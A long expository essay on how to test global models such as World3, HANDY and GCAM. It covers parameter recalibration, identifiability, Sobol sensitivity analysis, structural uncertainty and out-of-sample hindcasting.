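The search changed 21 of the 35 parameters. It raised labour participation from 0.75 to 1.02. The model multiplies the number of people aged 15 to 64 by this parameter to get the labour force, so the recalibrated model has 102 workers for every 100 people of working age, a group that includes students, parents at home and the seriously ill.

This impossible value may do little harm in the model. World3 compares the number of jobs with the labour force, and capital stands idle only when there are more jobs than workers. Once the labour force is large enough, raising participation further changes nothing, so 1.02 may be just one of many values that fit equally well. A modeller could have ruled it out by setting an upper bound in advance.

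The largest change on the published list is in the average lifetime of industrial capital, which rises 662 percent, from a default of 2 years to 15.24. The 2-year default is almost certainly wrong. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, which cites page 221 of the 1974 technical report, gives 14 years. OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario_8*, a run meant to make capital last 25 percent longer, uses lifetimes of 18 years for industrial capital and 2.5 years for agricultural inputs such as fertiliser. Those values fit defaults of about 14 and 2 years respectively.

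With a default industrial capital lifetime of 2 years, industry in World3 would shrink from 1900 onwards even if it reinvested all its output, but in BAU it grows for more than a century. Of every 300 units of industrial capital, 150 would wear out each year, while output would be only 95 units with 5 percent of capital in extraction. The 2-year figure is probably the lifetime of agricultural inputs, which Wolfram's *Scenario_1* lists as 2 years. The two parameters have similar short names, alic1 and alai1.

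If only the printed default is wrong, the lifetime rose by 9 percent, which is one of the smaller changes, and the article's abstract wrongly lists it among the largest. If the search itself started from 2 years, industry could not survive in the initial model, and the search may have adjusted other parameters to compensate before it reached a reasonable lifetime. The search may instead have varied the lifetime of agricultural inputs under the wrong name, in which case fertiliser lasts 15 years in the recalibrated model. A wrong printed default seems the most likely explanation because the fitted value is so close to 14.

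More seriously, the delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. Yet the proxy for pollution is atmospheric carbon dioxide, which enters the air as soon as it is emitted. The fit most likely lengthened the delay because pollution in World3 had been growing faster than carbon dioxide, and a longer delay was the easiest way to slow pollution's growth. Nebel and colleagues themselves suspect that the proxy is at fault, because it leaves out many pollutants and because oceans and forests absorb part of the emissions. In either case, the parameter no longer represents a delay. Preston and colleagues describe the general risk that, when no parameter values let a model match reality, the fitted values become a compromise that hides the model's faults.

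In the equations for pollution generation, the search adjusted constants that work only as a product. The article lists increases of 3, 10 and 11 percent in the persistent fraction, the emission factor and the toxicity of industrial materials. It also lists decreases of 6 and 23 percent in two constants for agricultural pollution, and an increase of 53 percent in a factor that multiplies both kinds of pollution. If the equations are those of 1974, these six changes have the same effect as two, a 93 percent increase in industrial pollution per unit of resources and an 11 percent increase in agricultural pollution per unit of inputs. The published growth rates of carbon dioxide can barely determine even those two, because growth rates do not depend on the scale of emissions.

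Several other values are hard to believe. Converting land for towns and factories takes half a year instead of ten years, and potential farmland grows from 3.2 to 4.2 billion hectares. Each can be checked against evidence from outside the model.

A comparison of the two recalibrations is another check, since both teams adjusted World3-03.

| Parameter | Default | Fitted to 1995–2012, without and with limits | Fitted to fifty years |
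| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial capital per unit of yearly output | 3 | 3.64 and 3.64 | 3 |
| Delay before families adjust to new incomes, years | 20 | 26 and 28 | 13 |
| Delay before health services take effect, years | 20 | 25 and 21 | 38 |
| Delay before people notice longer lives, years | 20 | 24 and 28 | 34 |
| Food lost in processing | 10% | 35%, estimated from waste data | 10.4% |

One team found that families adjust more slowly than the default, and the other found that they adjust faster. Some of the disagreement could be real, because the periods and the data differ. But if the delays were well determined, two fits of the same model should at least agree on whether the delays are longer or shorter than the default.

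### Where the search begins

A search that changes one parameter at a time can work poorly when parameters compensate for each other. Suppose the true logistic curve has a ceiling of 20 and a growth rate of 0.0291, and the search starts from 10 and 0.03, where the fit is already within 3 percent. Changing only the ceiling to 20 makes the model 9 percent too high in year 100. Changing only the growth rate to 0.0291 makes it 7 percent too low. Changing both gives a perfect fit. A one-at-a-time search can reach the true values only in many small alternating steps, and it may stop before then because each step improves the fit so little.

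The search that recalibrated World3 changed most parameters once or twice and a few of them dozens of times. Nebel and colleagues accept that it may have found a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better set of parameters exists elsewhere. To test this, they repeated the search from different starting values for the resource stock. The search that started from the BAU stock ended slightly below it, and the one that started from half the BAU stock ended almost at the BAU value. The one that started from twice the BAU stock, as in BAU2, ended at 1.3 times the BAU stock, with a slightly lower total error than the search that started from the BAU stock.

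So the estimate of the world's resources depended on where the search started. But two of the three starts led to roughly BAU's stock, which suggests that the data have some influence on the estimate. This influence can only be indirect, because the resource series records how fast fossil fuel use grows, not how much is left. In BAU's curve, the share of capital needed for extraction stays at 5 percent until 40 percent of the resources are gone. Until then, the size of the stock does not affect any of the other series, so it influences the fit only through the later years.

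The team also tried two other sets of weights and, because both gave a higher total error, concluded that its own weights were reasonable. But the weights are a judgement about the quality of the data, and the total error cannot show whether that judgement is right. If the team computed the new totals with the new weights, they are not comparable with the old one, since the same parameter set that scores 0.27 would score 0.48 if all eight series counted equally. If it used the original weights, the new searches were bound to do worse because they had minimised a different total.

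A policymaker would most want to know what causes the collapse. In the recalibrated run, as in BAU, the cause is resource depletion, though pollution peaks about fifty years later. Nebel and colleagues nevertheless write that "the origin is ambiguous", since resources and pollution are the two sectors with the least accurate data. Their run rules out pollution as the cause mainly by delaying its effects for more than a century, and that delay is based on a doubtful proxy.

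The team argues that the dynamics of the system matter more than the value of any one parameter, and that every recalibration they ran kept the pattern of overshoot and collapse. This reasonably answers the objection that the individual values are uncertain, because if every parameter set that fits the data leads to collapse, it does not matter which one is right.

But they searched only a small part of the possible parameter sets. Every search started from BAU, BAU2 or the same parameters with half the resources, and all of these starting points lead to collapse. They say a systematic search was beyond the scope of the article. CT, which ends in a moderate decline, matched the record about as well as BAU2 in Branderhorst's comparison, so a search that started near CT might well have found parameters with a similar error and no collapse. The agreement among the runs therefore reflects World3's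 equations and the chosen starting points more than the fifty years of data.

### What would narrow the choice

A longer record helps. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), Karami, Smirnova and colleagues measured how much, using growth curves and models of epidemics. They generated artificial data from models with known parameters, added noise, and fitted each model again, 500 times for each set-up. They then computed a plausible range for each parameter and took the logarithm of the ratio between its upper and lower ends:

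index = log₁₀(upper end ÷ lower end)

An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower end. If the data allowed a logistic ceiling anywhere between 10 and 20, the index would be 0.3. The index generally fell as the record got longer and rose when more parameters had to be estimated together.

Waiting for a longer record is a problem when the aim is to forecast collapse. The two logistic curves are 3 percent apart again by about year 113 and 19 percent apart by year 150, but by then the population is already approaching the lower ceiling. A ceiling becomes identifiable because it slows growth, and the forecast was supposed to predict that slowdown.

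A tester can get information earlier by measuring more of the model's variables. Suppose births in the logistic example stay at 40 per thousand people, and crowding slows growth by raising deaths. With a ceiling of 10, deaths rise from 10.3 per thousand at the start to 15.1 in year 100. With a ceiling of 20, they rise from 11.0 to 13.4. The populations in year 100 are almost identical, but the death rates differ by 13 percent, which a tester could detect from an ordinary register of deaths. In the epidemic models of Karami and colleagues, adding counts of infectious and recovered people to counts of new cases greatly narrowed the estimates of how fast the disease progresses and people recover.

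World3 has intermediate variables of this kind, such as the extraction share. A data series for that share would test BAU's route to collapse far more directly than another series for population or income. If the share stayed flat while cumulative extraction rose, either BAU's curve would be wrong or the stock would be larger than BAU assumes. Either error could be found decades before a fall in industrial output. The pollution delay is harder to measure because nobody can observe the pollution that has yet to reach people, but chemists could measure how long particular substances take to arrive and average the results.

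A parameter that is measured independently no longer has to be fitted. Surveys can establish what fraction of adults work, and company accounts show how long machines last. Waste statistics gave a processing loss more than three times the value that the other team's search left almost unchanged. Each fixed value also leaves the remaining parameters fewer ways to compensate for each other. But the measurements have to match the model's definitions. The lifetime of industrial capital, for example, is an average over buildings that stand for decades and tools that last a few years, so it changes when the mix does.

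A modeller can also require a model to match several patterns at once, but the patterns have to be independent. Four independent patterns that each rule out three quarters of the possible parameter sets leave only one set in 256. Four curves that all rise with the economy leave many more. For World3, more independent patterns would include the difference between rich and poor countries, and how industry and births responded to a sudden rise in oil prices. Modellers usually smooth the data, as Nebel and colleagues did for five of their series, but smoothing removes much of this variation. They did so because World3 does not represent short-term shocks, and that limitation means modellers cannot use some of the most informative data to test it.

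Without collecting new data, testers could also check which parameters a record can determine. They would run World3 with known parameters, add errors as large as those in the proxies, and see whether the search recovers the parameters. Preston and colleagues recommend this check for any fitted model. They also describe testing how well the data determine one particular parameter by fixing it at a series of values and refitting all the others each time. For the resource stock, testers would find the best fit at 1 trillion units, at 1.5 trillion, at 2 trillion and so on. If the error hardly changed, the record could not determine the stock, even if a single search had produced a precise figure.

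## Varying the assumptions

The data may leave World3's resource stock uncertain by a factor of two, but this matters only if the model's conclusion depends on the stock. Modellers check this with sensitivity analysis, varying a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. They don't need data on the output, so they can examine the whole run to 2100, including future decades.

### One input at a time, or all of them together

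The simplest method is to change one input at a time, keeping the others at their default values. For World3's roughly 400 constants, this takes about 400 runs. The method needs little computation, but it tests only settings close to the defaults and misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Suppose a country has a famine only if its harvest fails while its grain reserve is empty. By default, the harvest is good and the reserve is stocked. If a modeller changes only one of these, the other still feeds everyone. Varying one input at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, yet changing both causes a famine.

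Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, over their whole ranges. Its best-known measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs:

first-order index = variance of (average output once this input is known) ÷ variance of output

total index = 1 − variance of (average output once all the other inputs are known) ÷ variance of output

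The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that, on average, disappears when someone learns the value of that input alone. The total index is the share that, on average, remains when someone learns the value of every other input. The difference between the two comes from the input's interactions with other inputs.

In the example, suppose the harvest fails half the time and, independently, the reserve is empty half the time. Famine, scored as 1 and otherwise 0, occurs in one case out of four, so the average output is 0.25 and its variance is 0.25 − 0.25², or 0.1875. The average output is 0 when the harvest is good and 0.5 when it fails. The variance of these two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index of the harvest is 0.0625 ÷ 0.1875, or one third. The reserve has the same index by symmetry. The total index of each is 1 minus the other's first-order index, or two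 thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction.

The indices depend on the ranges the modeller assumes. If each failure has a one in ten chance of happening, each one's first-order index falls to 9 percent and its total index rises to 91 percent. When a disaster requires two rare events to happen together, most of the variance comes from their interaction.

A standard way to estimate the indices is to draw two independent collections of random parameter sets and then, for each parameter, make a copy of the first collection that takes that parameter's values from the second. With 1,000 sets in each collection and 400 parameters, this takes 402,000 model runs. A computer can do this quickly for World3, but not for a large process-based IAM.

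The inputs held fixed also affect what a test can show. Martelloni, Di Patti and colleagues (2019), in *MEDEAS-World model calibration for the study of the energy transition*, used a system dynamics model of the world's energy and economy with about 4,000 parameters and variables. They varied the growth rates of all renewable energy sources together, from 0 to 50 percent a year, while income per person and population followed one fixed path. No growth rate brought emissions down to the lowest of three pathways consistent with 2 °C of warming, and they concluded that income and population influence the model more than renewables do. That may well be true of the model, but the test used only one path for income and population, so it can't show how much further renewables would cut emissions on a different path.

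### Ten percent changes to World3

Critics of World3 have often argued that small changes to its parameters produce quite different futures. In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh varied the parameters one at a time and noted which ones affected the main variables most. These included the capital needed per unit of output, the lifetime of industrial capital, the share of output going to consumption, desired family size and the fertility of land. They then changed several of these together, by 10 percent each. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) describe four of the combinations in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*.

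| Combination | Capital per unit of output | Share of output consumed | Lifetime of capital | Childbearing years | Desired family size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower industry | +10% | +10% | −10% | unchanged | unchanged |
| Slower industry, more births | +10% | +10% | −10% | −10% | +10% |
| Faster industry | −10% | −10% | +10% | unchanged | unchanged |
| Faster industry, fewer births | −10% | −10% | +10% | +10% | −10% |

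(Fewer childbearing years mean more births per year in World3, because women have the same number of children in a shorter time.)

Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three parameters by 10 percent in 1975 averted the collapse of population. The three were probably those of the slower-industry combination. The simplified equations show why such changes have so much effect:

yearly growth of capital = (1 − extraction share) ÷ 3 × investment share − 1 ÷ 14

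If extraction takes 5 percent of capital, and agriculture and services take 20 percent of output and consumption 43 percent, investment gets the remaining 37 percent. Investment then adds 11.7 percent to capital each year and wear removes 7.1 percent, so capital grows by 4.6 percent and doubles in about 15 years. After the three changes, investment adds 9.4 percent and wear removes 7.9 percent, so growth drops to 1.5 percent and doubling takes 47 years. Neither investment nor wear changes by more than a fifth, but growth falls by two thirds because it is the small difference between them. The opposite changes raise growth to 8 percent.

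The three changes hardly interact. They reduce growth by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points when made one at a time, a total of about 3.2, and by 3.1 when made together.

Vermeulen and de Jongh changed these constants only from 1975, so they kept the model's earlier fit and simulated a change in behaviour in that year. If the World3 team had misjudged the constants by 10 percent, the error would have been there from the start of the run in 1900. Over seventy years, industry grows 23-fold at 4.6 percent a year and 3-fold at 1.5 percent, so the altered model would have departed from the historical record well before 1975 unless other errors compensated. The result is a good argument against treating BAU as a forecast, since modest changes in behaviour can put off the collapse, but a weaker argument that measurement errors make the model useless.

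Austin and Cottler analysed Forrester's world model in 1977 and argued that the output of a model so sensitive to its parameters would have little practical interest. They also discussed whether people could relieve the world's problems by changing the sensitive parameters in reality.

### Castro and Turner

De Jongh analysed the model's sensitivity further in 1978, and the dispute revived in 2012 when Turner's *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* argued that data still confirmed the business-as-usual (BAU) scenario, in which diverting capital and energy into extracting resources leads to global collapse by about 2015. Castro answered in the same journal that it was premature to argue for an imminent collapse on the basis of simulation models, and objected that World3 was too sensitive. Turner reran the model with the critics' parameter changes and replied in 2013. Herrington reports that the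 reruns confirmed the sensitivity but still showed overshoot and collapse.

This seems to contradict Vermeulen and de Jongh, who had found a way to avert the collapse. The end date of the runs may explain the difference. If resource use grows as fast as industry, a stock that would last 250 years at the 1975 rate of use lasts 56 years at 4.6 percent growth, until about 2031, and 105 years at 1.5 percent, until about 2080. Population keeps growing for a while after industry declines, so a graph that stops in 2100 might show little or no fall in population, even though the cause of a fall remains.

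Castro had the better argument about the date. The world economy did not collapse by 2015, and when Heath and colleagues compared BAU with data to 2016, real industrial output per person had recently begun to exceed the model's figure. Turner's reruns give only modest support to a claim about the behaviour mode, because a few altered runs cover a tiny part of the range of results that 400 uncertain constants could produce.

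### A million runs

Heath and colleagues covered much more of it. They rewrote the 1974 version of World3 in a faster programming language and gave every parameter a probability distribution. They calculated the spread from data where the team's technical report contained enough, and chose it themselves elsewhere. For example, they used 15 to 20 percent of a parameter's value if that value rested on intuition or a single source. They admit that these choices were essentially arbitrary. They then drew a complete set of parameters at random, ran the model, and repeated this a million times.

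In 2030, population varied by 1.5 billion across the middle half of the runs and by 3.8 billion across the middle 90 percent, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in BAU. The standard deviation of industrial output per person in 2000 was about $110, compared with a BAU value of $300. Pollution was the least certain variable. The median population stayed well below BAU's, so BAU is not a typical run for population.

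The shapes varied much less. Heath and colleagues plotted 100 of the runs, and most followed a path like BAU's. One stayed low throughout, and two rose slowly to 2100 without falling. The researchers conclude that more than 95 percent of all the runs have nearly the same shape and that a future without a severe decline is improbable in the model.

The 100 plotted runs are good evidence for this conclusion, but the figure of 95 percent is based on percentile lines, which are weaker evidence. A percentile line shows the population that a given share of the runs are below in each year, so it does not follow any single run. By the late twenty-first century, most runs are near 3.5 billion. A run that had levelled off at 3.5 billion would be in the same band as one that had reached 8 billion and fallen. Counting the collapses requires defining collapse and checking each run.

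The design also kept the runs fairly similar. For each table function, Heath and colleagues drew one random number and moved the whole curve up or down by it, so no part of a curve could rise while another part fell. The runs therefore never included an extraction curve that climbs earlier but ends lower, as it might if substitutes became available. They also drew all the parameters independently. An economy with longer-lived buildings and machines may well need more capital per unit of output, so the constants for capital lifetime and capital per unit of output should probably vary together.

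### HANDY, a model with four equations

Some researchers prefer models small enough to explore thoroughly. In *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model*, Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019) object that World3 has hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters, which makes it easy to criticise despite its builders' claims of robustness. They exaggerate its size, but World3's 400 or so constants are still more than anyone can estimate well.

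They work with a version of HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), which Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay published in 2014. HANDY describes societies between the invention of farming and the use of fossil fuels. Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, set out its four equations, which in words are:

yearly change in commoners = (their birth rate − their death rate) × commoners

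yearly change in elites = (their birth rate − their death rate) × elites

yearly change in nature = regeneration rate × nature × (capacity − nature) − depletion rate × commoners × nature

yearly change in wealth = depletion rate × commoners × nature − consumption by commoners − consumption by elites

Only commoners work, and everything they take from nature becomes wealth. As long as wealth stays above a threshold, which rises with the population, each commoner consumes a subsistence ration and each member of the elite consumes a multiple of it. Below the threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion:

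consumption per commoner = ration × wealth ÷ threshold

The death rate rises from a normal rate to a famine rate as consumption falls from a full ration to zero. If elites consume ten times as much as commoners and wealth has fallen to half the threshold, commoners get half a ration, and their death rate is halfway between the normal and famine rates. Elites get five rations, so their death rate is normal and their numbers continue to grow. They go hungry only when wealth falls below a tenth of the threshold. An unequal society can therefore run out of workers even where nature could have supported them.

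Without elites, the steady state is easy to work out. Population is constant only when deaths equal births, which fixes consumption per person at one value. Each worker produces depletion rate × nature, so in a steady state

nature = consumption per person ÷ depletion rate

A society that depletes nature twice as fast ends up with half as much of it. Nature regenerates fastest at half its capacity, and the depletion rate that keeps it there supports the most people. The table gives the steady states that follow from the equations, along with the outcomes Patry and colleagues found in runs without shocks.

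| Depletion rate, as a multiple of the best one | Nature in the steady state, % of capacity | Population in the steady state, % of the maximum | Outcome of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | Settles into the steady state |
| 2.5 | 20 | 64 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 4 | 12.5 | 44 | Collapses and recovers in repeated cycles |
| 5.5 | 9 | 33 | Nature falls to zero; no recovery |

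At the two highest rates the steady state still exists on paper, but the society doesn't settle there.

The permanent collapse in the last row depends partly on how the computer handles small numbers. Both terms in the equation for nature are multiplied by the amount of nature left, so in the exact equations nature can shrink towards zero but never reach it, and it would grow back once the people were gone. A computer solves the equations in finite steps, which can take nature below zero. When that happens, Patry and colleagues set nature to zero, and it stays there. They also set the population to zero when it falls to two units or fewer. Such cutoffs are sensible, since one person can't found a population, but they are extra assumptions that determine whether a deep collapse is permanent.

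The outcome can also depend on starting conditions. Tonnelier showed in 2023 that HANDY, with the same parameters, can either reach a sustainable steady state or cycle between prosperity and scarcity. A study that varies the parameters but always starts from the same society could miss one of these outcomes.

Sendera (2019), in *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model*, calculated first-order and total Sobol indices for HANDY and four simplified versions, using a single measure of the quality of a society as the output. Sendera generated data by running HANDY and tried fitting only the parameters that ranked as sensitive. This recovered acceptable parameter values, but the forecasts were no better than those from the ordinary fit. Because the data came from HANDY, the exercise compared fitting methods and could not show whether HANDY describes any society. The sensitivity ranking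 might also change with another output, such as the number of years before a collapse.

### Random shocks and nonrenewable resources

HANDY doesn't include outside shocks such as plagues, invasions or bad harvests. Patry and colleagues represented them by raising or lowering the population by a few percent each year, with the amount drawn at random from a bell curve. They ran each set-up 1,000 times for 1,500 simulated years, always without elites, and counted a run as collapsed when one of the variables reached zero.

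With the best depletion rate, fewer than 10 percent of the runs collapsed until the typical yearly shock reached about 18 percent of the population. At 2.5 times that rate, the same was true for shocks of up to about 10 percent. At four times the rate, almost no runs collapsed with shocks of up to 3 percent, but a large share did with shocks of 10 percent. At 5.5 times, more than 80 percent collapsed whatever the size of the shocks, although small shocks let some societies go through a few extra cycles first.

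Patry and colleagues describe HANDY's results as robust to shocks of up to about 10 percent of the population in their abstract, but about 3 percent in their conclusion. The lower figure fits the results better, because at 10 percent the cycles vanish from the averaged curves and the heavily depleting societies often die out. Averaging may explain part of the cycles' disappearance, since runs that have drifted out of step average to a flat line even if each one still cycles.

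The study describes larger shocks as extremely rare in the real world. But its shocks are independent from year to year and hit only the population. A drought also reduces harvests, a war also destroys wealth, and an epidemic can last for years. A society that survives 3 percent shocks in this study might not survive a run of bad years that reduced its population, harvests and stores together.

In September 2026, Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, added a stock of resources that people can only use up. Their version has a single class of people and limits how much each of them can extract:

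extraction from nature = *h* × population × nature ÷ (population + nature)

Nobody can extract more than *h* from nature, however abundant it is. In one run, each person consumed 1.5 units and *h* was 1, so the population could last only while nonrenewable resources made up the difference. Tripling the initial stock of these resources raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, much as doubling the resources only delays collapse in World3. With a very large stock, the society could seem stable for a long time. When each person consumed 0.6 units, the population settled at a level that nature could support after the nonrenewable resources were gone.

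They also tried to rescue a society heading for collapse. Cutting *h* from 2.5 to 1.4 made it last longer, but it still died out. Cutting consumption at the same moment saved it. If they had acted slightly later, or left extraction slightly higher, recovery would have been impossible. So a model with four equations can be as sensitive to small changes as World3.

None of these studies fits HANDY to the history of a real society. Patry and colleagues chose their depletion rates to show different behaviours, and Badoual and colleagues write that realistic predictions about the present world are beyond their scope. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, compare models of this kind to analogies. Such a model can correct a mistaken assumption or suggest an explanation, but its parts aren't tied to measurements, so it can't give reliable forecasts.

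Easter Island shows the risk of reading too much into simple models. In the 1990s, the economists Brander and Taylor built a model with just two variables, population and renewable resources, to explain why the island's population had supposedly crashed in the 1600s. The model produced a collapse from few assumptions. Badoual and colleagues report that recent research, including work on ancient genomes, has shown that the crash did not happen. The mechanism remains possible, but the model made a false account of the island's history seem well explained.

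### What parameter changes leave fixed

All these tests except a few of the HANDY variations deal with doubt about the numbers in the equations (parameter uncertainty) rather than the equations themselves (structural uncertainty). In each of the million runs of World3, nothing refilled the resource stock and one variable stood for all long-lived pollutants. Heath and colleagues acknowledge that a model without a renewable resource is almost bound to collapse, and that lumping could cause larger errors than the uncertain parameters. The agreement among their runs, like the overshoot that persisted in Nebel's recalibrations, therefore shows what World3's structure implies but is not evidence that the structure is right.

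A result can survive every possible parameter change and still depend on a missing term. Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, describe an economy that lives off its environment with equations of this form:

yearly change in economy = economy × (*a* × environment − *b*)

yearly change in environment = environment × (*c* − *d* × economy)

The same equations describe predators and prey. Their solutions cycle for ever for any positive values of the four constants, unless the two quantities start exactly in balance, so varying the constants in a sensitivity analysis would never produce a run that settled down. But these equations let the environment grow without limit when nobody uses it, which Wang and Zhi admit is a simplification for mathematical convenience. If the environment's growth has a ceiling, as in the logistic curve, the cycles die out, however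 high the ceiling is.

A century of data might not reveal that a model has left out the environment's ceiling. If the environment can grow by 2 percent a year and the economy keeps it near a fifth of that ceiling, small cycles shrink by only about 18 percent in a hundred years. An observer with noisy data could easily mistake them for permanent cycles.

To test structure, modellers have to change the equations. Patry and colleagues made a small change to HANDY, replacing the sharp corners in its consumption and death-rate formulas with smooth curves. This slightly changed the sizes of some swings but not the outcomes. Other changes can reverse the outcome. Akhavan and Yorke let some elites become commoners, which sometimes prevented a collapse. Badoual and colleagues let a growing population reduce nature's capacity, and compared different rules for how that capacity recovers, keeping all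 other parameters fixed. The society went through a crisis and then reached a steady state if the capacity recovered when the population fell, even after a delay, but died out if the damage was permanent.

A modeller can include such alternatives in a global sensitivity analysis by adding a switch to the inputs, for example 0 for permanent damage and 1 for recoverable damage. The switch's Sobol indices then measure how much of the variation in the output comes from the choice of equation. But this covers only the alternatives that somebody has thought of. Changing the structure one step at a time can also miss interactions, just as changing parameters one at a time can. Edmonds and Gershenson warn that someone who starts with the simplest model and adds one process after another may never reach an adequate model, because some processes matter only in combination.

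One way to vary the assumptions is to use several related models that make different compromises. In the 1970s, Mesarovic and Pestel built a world model with ten regions where World3 has one, and concluded that collapses would strike different regions at different times and for different reasons. If that model is closer to the truth, World3's single global peak and decline is partly a result of averaging across regions. The energy model of Dale and colleagues (2012) includes the renewable supply that World3 lacks, yet it still shows a sharp fall in total energy production after 2060 despite strong growth in renewables. This supports the possibility of a downturn better than more runs of World3 would, because the omission of renewables cannot explain the fall.

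Agreement between models counts for more when they share fewer assumptions. A recalibrated World3 shares nearly all of its structure with the original. HANDY, its later versions and Wang and Zhi's model all descend from the predator–prey equations, so it is unsurprising that they all allow a society to exhaust the resources it lives on. None of them has a price that rises as a resource becomes scarce, so their agreement cannot be evidence against Solow's objection.

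## Predicting data the model has not seen

Models that share assumptions can share mistakes, which only data can reveal. The most informative data are those not used to build or adjust the model. Modellers call a comparison with such data an out-of-sample test, or a hindcast if the data come from the past.

Calibration can hide almost any fault in a model by distorting a parameter, as it probably did with the 116-year pollution delay in the recalibrated World3. It can't do this for data that played no part in the fit. A modeller with a record from 1900 to 2020 could test a model as follows:

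1. Pick a cut-off year, say 1980, and set aside everything later.
2. Choose the equations, proxies and parameter values using only the earlier data.
3. Fix the tolerance and the naive benchmark.
4. Run the model past 1980, using only inputs that people could have known or guessed in that year.
5. Compare the output with the data set aside, and calculate the skill score against the benchmark.

Comparing a model with the data at a single date can be misleading, because a wrong projection sometimes crosses the observed curve. Careful testers therefore compare the two at several dates and repeat the test with different cut-offs between the data used to fit the model and the data held back.

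Hindsight can also influence hindcasts. Someone who builds a population model "as of 1960" today knows that birth rates fell, and will probably include a reason for them to fall. A forecast published in 1960 was made without that knowledge, so old forecasts make the cleanest tests. Turner's comparison of the 1972 scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000 was a test of this kind. Branderhorst's comparison was less clean, because some of the later data may have influenced the 2004 version of the model. The two recalibrated versions of World3 were fitted to nearly the whole record, and few years of new data are available to test them.

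### Supplying the true inputs

Every model takes some inputs from outside. A hindcaster has to decide whether to give the model the true values of these inputs or the values that people expected at the time. The true values usually make the test much easier. Suppose a country's population grows by 30 percent over twenty years and food consumption per person grows by 5 percent, so total consumption grows by 36.5 percent. A model that receives the true population and assumes constant consumption per person predicts growth of 30 percent. Its total is only about 5 percent too low, but all of its predicted growth comes from the population figures it was given.

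Running a model with the actual values of its inputs can expose a fault that would be hidden if the inputs were forecast too. Suppose a model calculates energy use as GDP multiplied by energy per dollar, and energy use is 100 in 1990. By 2005, GDP has grown by 50 percent and energy per dollar has fallen by 20 percent, so energy use is 120. In 1990 the modeller expected GDP to grow by 30 percent, and the model had energy per dollar falling by 10 percent. The complete forecast was therefore 117, close to the actual figure. With actual GDP growth, the model gives 135, which exposes its error in energy per dollar.

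| Run | GDP | Energy per dollar | Energy use in 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | 1.5 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Forecast with the GDP expected in 1990 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 117 |
| Hindcast with true GDP | 1.5 | 0.9 | 135 |

The forecast was only 3 units too low because the GDP error lowered it by 18 units and the model's own error raised it by 15. Running the model with both forecast and true GDP separates the two errors. The forecast run shows how far a policymaker in 1990 could have trusted the number, while the run with true GDP shows how well the model represents energy use.

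In *Hindcasting and IAMs*, Chaturvedi, Smith and colleagues (2012) hindcast GCAM, one of the large process-based IAMs, with true inputs. Their version divided the American energy system into fifty states, and they looked only at energy use in buildings. They calibrated one copy to 1990 and another to 2005, ran both to 2100 in five-year steps, and checked how well the 1990 copy reproduced 2005. Both copies received actual population and GDP. For other inputs, they used data where available, held some constant, and interpolated others between 1990 and 2005. Interpolation gave the 1990 copy some information about 2005 that nobody had in 1990.

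Even with this help, the results were mixed. The 1990 copy was fairly close on floor space, and its error there had little effect on the long-run projections. It did worse on total energy use, and that error carried through into the later projections. It was accurate for gas and most other fuels, so the error came mainly from electricity. Home cooling had the largest relative error in 2005, and the team thought the power drawn by plugged-in appliances might be even harder to predict.

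The same team tested GCAM's agricultural component from 1990 to 2010, supplying population, GDP and technology, including crop yields. These inputs determine much of the result, because food demand depends largely on population and income, and the land needed to meet it depends on yields. The model matched average world production of food crops fairly well, but not the fluctuations. It missed the growth in corn and palm fruit because it did not include governments' new policies promoting biofuels.

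Chaturvedi and colleagues planned to add the historical biofuel policies next, which is reasonable for testing how GCAM's farmers respond to demand. But each known event that a tester adds becomes an input the model no longer has to predict, and eventually there may be little left to predict. A slide in the same talk includes the questions "Conditional on what?" and where the line falls between model and assumption. Nobody in 1990 could have supplied the biofuel laws of 2005, so a fair estimate of GCAM's forecasting error has to include the error that comes from not knowing about them.

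Another obstacle is the amount of data that the team thought a detailed hindcast of every sector would take. The inputs used for buildings were not enough for agriculture. GCAM's sectors are also hard to separate, so testers can't easily run one alone the way the World3 team did.

### Growth and other broad patterns

A hindcast that takes actual GDP as an input doesn't test the model's forecasts of economic growth, and climate policy depends heavily on growth. At 1 percent annual growth, income per person rises 2.7-fold in a century, and at 2 percent it rises 7.2-fold. A richer world emits more unless its energy gets cleaner, but its people can more easily afford to deal with the damage, which weakens the case for sacrifices today.

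Antony Millner and Thomas McDermott tested this part of DICE in *Model Confirmation in Climate Economics* (2016). DICE calculates output from labour, capital and a productivity factor that grows at a rate set by the modeller. They ran this growth model in a long hindcast and concluded that its power to predict growth over the twentieth century was questionable. They argued that economists can still use such models to show how a policy depends on its assumptions, but that anyone who uses the numbers to choose a policy needs evidence for the economic components comparable to the evidence for climate models. This objection applies more to DICE's recommended carbon price than to the general lesson that early, gradual cuts limit the damage.

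Process-based IAMs have too many outputs for a single score, so some evaluators test them against stylised facts, which are broad regularities that hold across many countries or periods. For example, people use more energy as they get richer, but energy use per dollar of income tends to fall. Valeria Jana Schwanitz proposed such checks in 2013 as part of a wider procedure for evaluating IAMs. A run in which poor countries grew rich while using less energy per person would need an explanation, even if every equation looked sensible. A model can fail this check even if it makes no precise forecast. The check is weaker than an out-of-sample test because modellers already know the regularities and may have built them in. Regularities from the age of coal might also not hold in a future with cheap solar power.

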